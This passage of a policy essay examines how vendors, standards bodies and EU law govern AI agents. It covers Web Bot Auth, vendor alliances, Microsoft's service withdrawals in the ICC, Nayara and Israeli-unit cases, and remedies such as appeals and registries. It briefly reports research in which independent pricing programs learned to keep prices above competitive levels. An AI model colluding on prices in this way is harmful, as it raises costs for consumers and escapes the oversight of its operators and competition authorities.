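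The executive, Charlotte Wylie, said the group wanted to give customers an architecture to refer to when securing agents with the members' products. The architecture would give each agent an identity, limit its permissions and make its behaviour visible, so a company could notice when it strayed from its purpose.

A vendor alliance of this kind can work faster than the IETF because only its members need to agree. Customers might also get working connections sooner, because the members sell the products involved. But an alliance can choose its members, and so leave out likely critics, and it can keep its discussions private and objections unrecorded. The IETF publishes its minutes, so anyone can read Gillmor's objections to Web Bot Auth.

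Shared risk signals could increase the members' power over agents more than a shared message format would. If one member marked the expenses agent as compromised and the others acted on that signal automatically, the agent could lose access to all their services at once. This would help if a thief controlled the agent, but a false alarm would disrupt the company's work. The company also could not get around the block by switching to another member.

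If each customer decides how to respond to the signals, the alliance will mainly supply information. It would come much closer to meeting the four tests for a de facto regulator if every member had to enforce a common rule. It is not clear from the published aims which role the alliance will take.

### What a shared format leaves in private hands

An open standard can make messages compatible and still leave a private organisation to decide whose messages count.

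| Protocol | What it makes common | What private organisations still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | How an agent signs a web request | Which agents a traffic filter lists and how a site treats them |
| MCP | How an agent uses a tool | Which tools a store or company directory includes |
| A2A | How agents describe themselves and exchange tasks | Whose descriptions to believe |
| Identity assertion grant | How an identity provider vouches for a user and an agent | Which providers a relying party trusts and which connections a customer allows |

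Certificates already work this way. Every browser uses the same format, but a few root programmes decide which authorities to trust. The designers of Web Bot Auth expected other organisations to play a similar role. Meunier (2025), in *Web bot auth Glossary*, suggests that an AI company, a traffic filter, a website or a third party could issue credentials to agents. He also expects there to be catalogues that identify the owners of keys, and recommends safeguards, comparable to Certificate Transparency, against catalogue operators giving out false information. These safeguards would expose some kinds of cheating, but they would not oblige an operator to list anyone.

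Whoever runs a list can also affect how quickly an agent's operator can respond to the theft of a key. The draft lets a website get keys from a list instead of fetching them from each operator. Suppose a list publishes updates only at midnight. An operator that learns at 9:00 a.m. that a key was stolen can remove it from its own directory immediately, but a site that relies on the list may accept the thief's signatures for another 15 hours. The draft's remedy is to publish more often, which only the list's owner can do.

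A traffic filter's default settings also affect which agents can reach a site. The draft recommends that sites treat a signature they cannot check as neither genuine nor false, and apply their usual bot controls to the request. A filter could instead block all such requests unless the site's owner changed a setting. A small retailer that never changed the settings would turn away far more agents with this filter than with one that followed the draft, even if both used the same signatures.

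Certification could have a similar effect. If a large customer accepted only agents whose vendor had passed a private test of MCP support, the organisation running the test would control access to that customer. Anyone could still read the specification and build a compatible agent, but a small developer might not be able to afford the test.

Open standards still limit vendors by making them easier to replace. Any traffic filter can check a Web Bot Auth signature, so a retailer can replace Cloudflare without asking every agent to adopt a new method. This mainly benefits websites, not agent operators.

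### Telling capture from expertise

Capture means that a rule-making body comes to serve the companies it should constrain. Employees of Cloudflare and Google wrote the main Web Bot Auth draft, but this is weak evidence of capture. Both companies handle enormous amounts of web traffic, and a group without people from such companies could easily produce a standard that failed in use. Cloudflare's staff have also not all taken the same position. A few days before the Montréal meeting, Patton (2025), a Cloudflare employee, told another IETF group that he and Jonathan Hoyland feared the signature method might not be secure enough for this purpose.

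Better evidence would come from how the Web Bot Auth group handles objections and alternatives. A captured group would keep rivals off the agenda and write requirements that only its leading members' products could meet. So far the group has done neither. In July 2026 it scheduled 40 minutes each for the signature draft and the anonymous alternative (IETF, 2026). Developers have implemented the signature method in at least four programming languages, which suggests that companies can use it without Cloudflare's products.

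The changes to the charter are harder to interpret. An early version, IETF's *DRAFT Charter*, stated that the group's design should not introduce any new "choke points" around the identity of bots. The approved charter weakens this, requiring only that the group take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". But it also drops the early version's suggestion of two of Meunier's drafts as starting points, and it requires the group to address the effects on the openness of the web. A captured group might put that work off indefinitely, and the guidance that should contain it was already late in September.

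The best test for NIST would be to compare the responses to its concept paper with the guidance it eventually publishes. If NIST adopted vendors' suggestions without explanation and ignored well-supported ones from customers and researchers, that would suggest capture. If it gave technical reasons for its choices and sometimes recommended things that large vendors had opposed, ordinary expertise would be the better explanation.

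Researchers could test the effect of Web Bot Auth by sending two agents to the same 1,000 websites. Both would sign their requests correctly and behave identically, but one would come from an operator on Cloudflare's list and the other from a new, unknown operator. A third agent that did not sign its requests would provide a baseline. If sites admitted the unknown operator's agent no more often than the unsigned one, the open standard would have done little for newcomers, and access would depend on Cloudflare's list.

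## Accountability for private rules

An agent operator that Cloudflare leaves off its list can apply again, but no independent body routinely reviews Cloudflare's decisions. Most vendors' rules for agents work the same way. A company is accountable for its rules to the extent that outsiders can find out what it decided and why, and can get a bad decision changed. How much accountability vendors need depends partly on how well they would make rules without it.

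### The case for private rules

The case for letting vendors set rules for agents rests on four claims:

- they can see what agents do;
- they can act within minutes;
- they understand the technology;
- their rules apply across borders.

*Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and colleagues about the most powerful AI models, proposes that cloud companies act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. The companies would keep records, verify what developers report and sometimes enforce rules. They already know who rents their computers and how heavily each customer uses them, which supports the claim about what vendors can see.

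Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to support public regulation, so an opponent could accept their argument and still object to vendors writing the rules. A cloud company is also more likely to notice a customer training a huge model, which takes thousands of chips, than an agent paying a fraudulent invoice. A policy engine can check the payment's amount and recipient, but not whether the supplier delivered anything.

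The claim about speed is stronger, because agents often act too fast for a person to supervise. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) compares agent markets to high-speed share trading, which many people blame for the "flash crash" of 2010. A vendor can build safeguards into its gateway in advance and suspend an agent that gets past them, while a court usually takes weeks or longer to act.

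Speed matters when stopping an agent, but the decision about whether it may ever run again can take longer. A vendor could suspend the manufacturing company's expenses agent at 9:10 and have an independent reviewer decide by the end of the week whether the suspension was right.

Vendors know their own technology better than most public agencies do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, describes shared systems that would link an agent's actions to the people responsible for them, shape how agents deal with one another, and detect and repair harm. One example is a "rollback", which undoes what an agent has done. To reverse a payment, an engineer would need to know how the ledger, the payment service and the agent's permissions work together.

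A vendor cannot predict from that knowledge how agents will behave in a market. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) found too little evidence to predict the behaviour of even current agents. They cite experiments in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence of a similar effect among German petrol stations. A vendor that checked each toner retailer's pricing agent separately might see only ordinary price changes. A competition authority could demand records from all the retailers and would have more experience of judging them.

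The last claim is that a vendor can apply one rule in every country where it operates, while a national regulator's powers largely stop at the border. This is useful when an agent hosted in Ireland works for a British company and buys from an American shop. It also means executives in one country make rules for people in many others, who have little say over the company or the government it answers to.

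### The case against

Vendors that sell their own agents have a conflict of interest, as Meta did when it barred rival assistants from WhatsApp. In their 2025 paper *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar expect agents controlled by the dominant internet companies to increase surveillance and make those companies harder to leave. They want people to control their own agents. This would require open standards, wide access to computing power and capable models, and rules to stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

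Vendors lose customers when agents cause harm, which gives them good reason to set sensible safety rules but not to apply those rules fairly to competitors.

Another objection is that vendors often have no duty to give reasons. A customer that does not know which rule its agent broke cannot correct the mistake or show that the vendor was wrong. Vendors may answer that detailed reasons would teach criminals how to avoid detection. This justifies keeping a fraud score's exact formula secret, but a vendor could still name the rule and describe the general kind of evidence it used.

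Vendors will also make errors, and customers may have no effective appeal. Suppose a vendor hosts 100,000 agents, of which thieves have compromised 100. Its software detects 95 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

| | Compromised | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suspended** | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| **Not suspended** | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |

About 91% of the suspensions would be mistakes, even though the software classifies 99% of agents correctly. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless agents, about half the suspensions would still be mistakes.

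A vendor that fears appeals would let thieves back in has a reason to keep an agent suspended while somebody checks it. If a compromised agent could do enough damage, the vendor might be right to suspend all 1,094 agents for an hour, but suspending them for a month without a check would be much harder to defend.

The final objection is that a vendor's home government can pressure it. In February 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK Business and Trade Committee, asked Microsoft what would stop the White House from suspending cloud services the way it now imposes tariffs (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, said that a company that willingly cut off its customers would not stay in business for long, and that the United States had no interest in damaging one of its biggest exports.

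Milward also described practical protections. Microsoft has promised in its contracts to defend government customers in US courts, and it sells a version of Azure that can run some work while disconnected for a time. These protections would help in a short dispute, but less so if a lawful order took effect immediately and the court case lasted a year. The commercial argument is also weaker for a single unpopular customer than for a whole country, because losing one customer costs Microsoft very little.

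### The prosecutor's email

Three disputes in 2025 show how Microsoft withdraws services. All involved the kinds of accounts or cloud services that AI agents need, though none was about an agent.

In February 2025 President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and similar offences. In May, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025), an Associated Press article, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, according to court staff. Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

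*Life under sanctions* records that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told reporters the company's actions "did not in any way involve the cessation of services to ...". In a statement to the Danish media, Microsoft said it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official". These statements are consistent with the staff's account, because Microsoft could have kept serving the court while cutting off one person. They also leave open who disconnected him.

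In February 2026, a year after the sanctions began, Milward, a senior Microsoft executive, told MPs that the decision was the court's, not Microsoft's. Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct his evidence and apologised for an "inaccuracy", according to The Register's summary on Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*.

On October 9, 2026, the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court as a whole and gave the court and its supporters a six-month ultimatum (Anderson, *US sanctions against the ICC*, 2026). The US Treasury issued several exemptions the same day, including one that allows certain transactions with the court involving telecommunications and business software (Mr. Sanctions, *October 9, 2026*, 2026). The court's use of American software now depends on an exemption that the US government can withdraw.

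### Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy is an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. The EU imposed sanctions on Nayara on July 18, 2025, and within days the refiner lost access to its Microsoft email and other services.

Nayara went to the Delhi High Court on July 28. It said Microsoft had cut it off, without notice, from data and software it had paid for, based on Microsoft's own interpretation of EU sanctions, and that no American or Indian law required this. Microsoft restored the services by July 30, before the court had ruled. Microsoft said it was committed to its customers in India and was talking to the EU about keeping Nayara's services running.

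EU sanctions bind Microsoft's European subsidiaries, so the company had some reason for caution. But the quick reversal suggests it also had some choice about how to interpret the sanctions, unless EU officials had given it assurances in the meantime.

If the manufacturing company had been in Nayara's position, it could have lost all 200 of its agents at once. An agent whose identity and files came from Microsoft would have stopped working even if it ran on another company's cloud.

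### The Israeli military unit

The third withdrawal is the clearest example of a vendor enforcing its own rule. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It accepted that the new, more specific allegations needed an urgent review.

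Microsoft withdrew some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services 50 days after the article appeared. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees that Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The review had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's account, including details of the unit's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

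The Israeli military had given a different account in August, telling The Guardian that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud.

Microsoft did not look at the ministry's data, because it had promised customers not to in such investigations. It relied on its own financial records, emails and other documents. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information Microsoft could not obtain. This weakens the claim that vendors can see what their customers do, because a vendor that protects its customers' privacy may be unable to tell whether they are breaking its rules until somebody else finds out.

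Smith also wrote that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and, like any company, decides what to offer its customers. But Microsoft did more than choose a customer, because it had a general rule, investigated a possible breach and imposed a penalty. Its monitoring was weaker, and the unit may have found it fairly easy to leave if it could move to Amazon.

The US government made the rule in the ICC case and the EU made it in Nayara's, although Microsoft had to decide how to apply both. People can therefore welcome Microsoft's surveillance rule and object to what happened to Khan without being inconsistent. But both cases depended on the same power to disable an account, and neither customer could appeal to an independent reviewer within Microsoft's process.

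### What EU law requires

The EU's 2019 regulation on fairness for business users already requires app stores and other marketplaces where businesses sell to consumers to give reasons when they suspend a seller. They must normally give 30 days' notice before ending the service completely, but not if the law requires them to act sooner or the seller has repeatedly broken the rules. Larger platforms must also handle complaints, which is why Apple has a separate complaint system for EU law.

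A marketplace that sells agents only to companies probably falls outside this regulation because it does not serve consumers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing most of the regulation, arguing that newer laws overlap with much of it. The proposal would keep the rules on suspensions and complaints for a transitional period.

Under the Digital Services Act, a cloud provider that stores customers' data must give reasons if it suspends a customer in the EU because the customer's content is illegal or breaks the provider's terms. Platforms that publish content must usually also offer an internal complaint process and access to an independent dispute body, but ordinary cloud storage is exempt from both duties.

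None of this would clearly have helped in the three Microsoft cases. The ICC is in the Netherlands, but the sanctions concerned who Khan was, not anything he had stored. Nayara and the Israeli ministry are outside the EU. The biggest gap for agents is similar. If an identity provider disabled the expenses agent because of a high risk score, a law about stored content might not apply, because the provider would be judging the agent's conduct or security.

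### Access for rival assistants on Android

The EU has gone further in requiring equal treatment of rival assistants. On an Android phone, Google's Gemini can open a food delivery app and order a meal, but competing assistants cannot. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have Android phones. The Digital Markets Act requires Google to give competitors the same access to Android's features as its own services have, free of charge.

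The Commission opened proceedings on January 27, 2026 to specify what this means for AI, according to Pingen (2026), in *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*. Its final decision came on July 16. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that the decision covers 11 features, which let an assistant:

- respond to a spoken wake word or a press of the home button;
- use information from the screen, the phone's sensors and other apps;
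- carry out tasks in other apps and change the phone's settings;
- run in the background and use AI models stored on the phone.

Google has until August 1, 2027 to open most of these features. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. If Google adds a new function to any of the 11 features, competitors must get it at the same time as Google's own services.

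Suppose the manufacturing company's staff use a rival to Gemini to photograph receipts. From August 2027, if the employee agrees, that assistant should be able to open the expenses app and fill in the form, as Gemini can.

However, the assistant may need a certificate first. Google may set privacy and security conditions for five sensitive features, including the one that lets an assistant operate other apps on the screen. Google must publish draft conditions by February 1, 2027, start accepting applications on May 1, and decide on each one within four weeks.

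The Commission says that independent third parties will certify assistants alongside Google. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, is more sceptical, pointing out that Google approves the certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a consistent body of evidence of serious harm to users, but the decision does not explain how strong that evidence must be.

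Some of the conditions are also hard to check from outside. An engineer can test whether a connection to Android works, but people may reasonably disagree about whether an assistant is "adequately hardened" against the risks of agents. The Commission had been stricter with Apple in an earlier decision about connecting other companies' devices, saying that Apple could not choose which competitors benefited.

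Some screening seems reasonable, because an assistant that controls the screen could empty a user's bank account. The appeals process is much harder to justify, because a competitor that Google rejects would have to appeal to a body Google had chosen, much as a developer appeals to Apple about Apple's own store.

The Commission will supervise Google and receive regular reports, but outsiders will see less of them than the Commission first planned. Its draft decision would have required a public version of every report. Under the final decision, Google must supply public versions of its final reports on each feature, but of other reports only if the Commission asks for them. Competitors may therefore find it harder to spot problems and complain early.

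The decision is binding, but this procedure cannot lead to fines, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The Commission would need to open a separate case to punish Google for not complying.

In September Google appealed the order to the EU's General Court. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google says the order would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks. Google also argues that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). Google lets users install competing assistants, but the Commission complains that those assistants cannot do the same things as Gemini.

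### What each remedy would have changed

As a rough test of the main proposals for making private rules accountable, the table shows what each would probably have changed in the Microsoft cases.

| Remedy | ICC prosecutor | Nayara Energy | Israeli military unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice and reasons** | A record of who disconnected him and why | Time to copy data and go to court first | Little, since Microsoft published its reasons |
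| **Appeal to an outside body** | A ruling on whether the sanctions required the disconnection | A quick ruling on what EU sanctions required | A check on the evidence and on consistency with other cases |
| **Equal treatment of rival agents** | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Independent registry** | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| **Public licensing** | Depends on which government issued the licence | Possibly a duty to keep essential services running | A public body might have written the surveillance rule |

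A duty to give notice and reasons would be the least burdensome remedy. Microsoft would have had to record at the time who disconnected Khan, so Parliament might not have heard the wrong account a year later. Nayara could have used even five days' notice to copy its data. But notice also helps customers who have something to hide. If The Guardian is right that the Israeli unit moved its recordings within days, a formal warning might have made an investigation harder. A sensible rule would let a vendor act first in urgent cases but require it to explain within a fixed time.

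An outside appeal would do more, but only where the vendor has a choice. Nayara in effect got one by going to court, and had its services back within two days. A European appeal body could not have freed Microsoft from American sanctions, but it could have asked whether they required Microsoft to cut off Khan's email. In the Israeli case, a reviewer would have faced the same problem as Microsoft unless the ministry had agreed to open its files.

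Requiring platforms to treat competitors equally is the right remedy for cases such as Android and WhatsApp, where the platform favours its own assistant. It would not have helped these customers, because Microsoft was not competing with any of them, so a law that dealt only with competition would leave a customer in Nayara's position unprotected.

Supporters of independent registries want to take control of agents' legal identities away from vendors. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) argues that current identity products can show that somebody gave an agent technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person had the authority to give permission. The paper proposes an independent registry that would tie every agent to an identified person or organisation. Rules attached to the registration would take account of the relevant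 law, and software would check them each time the agent acted.

If courts supervised such a registry, a vendor could not erase an agent's legal identity on its own. The manufacturing company could show a new vendor or the ledger firm that its expenses agent was still properly registered. But registration would have made little difference in 2025, because it would not have obliged Microsoft to supply email, storage or tokens. A registry could also become a new point of control if companies admitted only registered agents. Blycha and colleagues list the registry's governance among their open questions.

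Licensing private regulators would change who makes the rules. In *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license these regulators and require AI companies to buy regulatory services from one of them. The government would set the goals and could withdraw the licence of a regulator that failed to meet them. A licensed regulator might write the rule on approving new suppliers, for example, and Microsoft's software would apply it. This would keep much of the private sector's speed and technical skill while separating the rule-maker from the company selling the agents. It would work badly if regulators competed for business by being lenient, so the government would have to check their results closely.

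A licence would not protect a vendor from pressure by its home government. Suppose the Netherlands licensed Microsoft on condition that it kept serving international courts, and the United States then withdrew its exemption for software. Microsoft would have to break one country's law or the other's. To avoid this, the ICC would need a supplier outside American control, or its own copies of the software and data that it could use without Microsoft's help.
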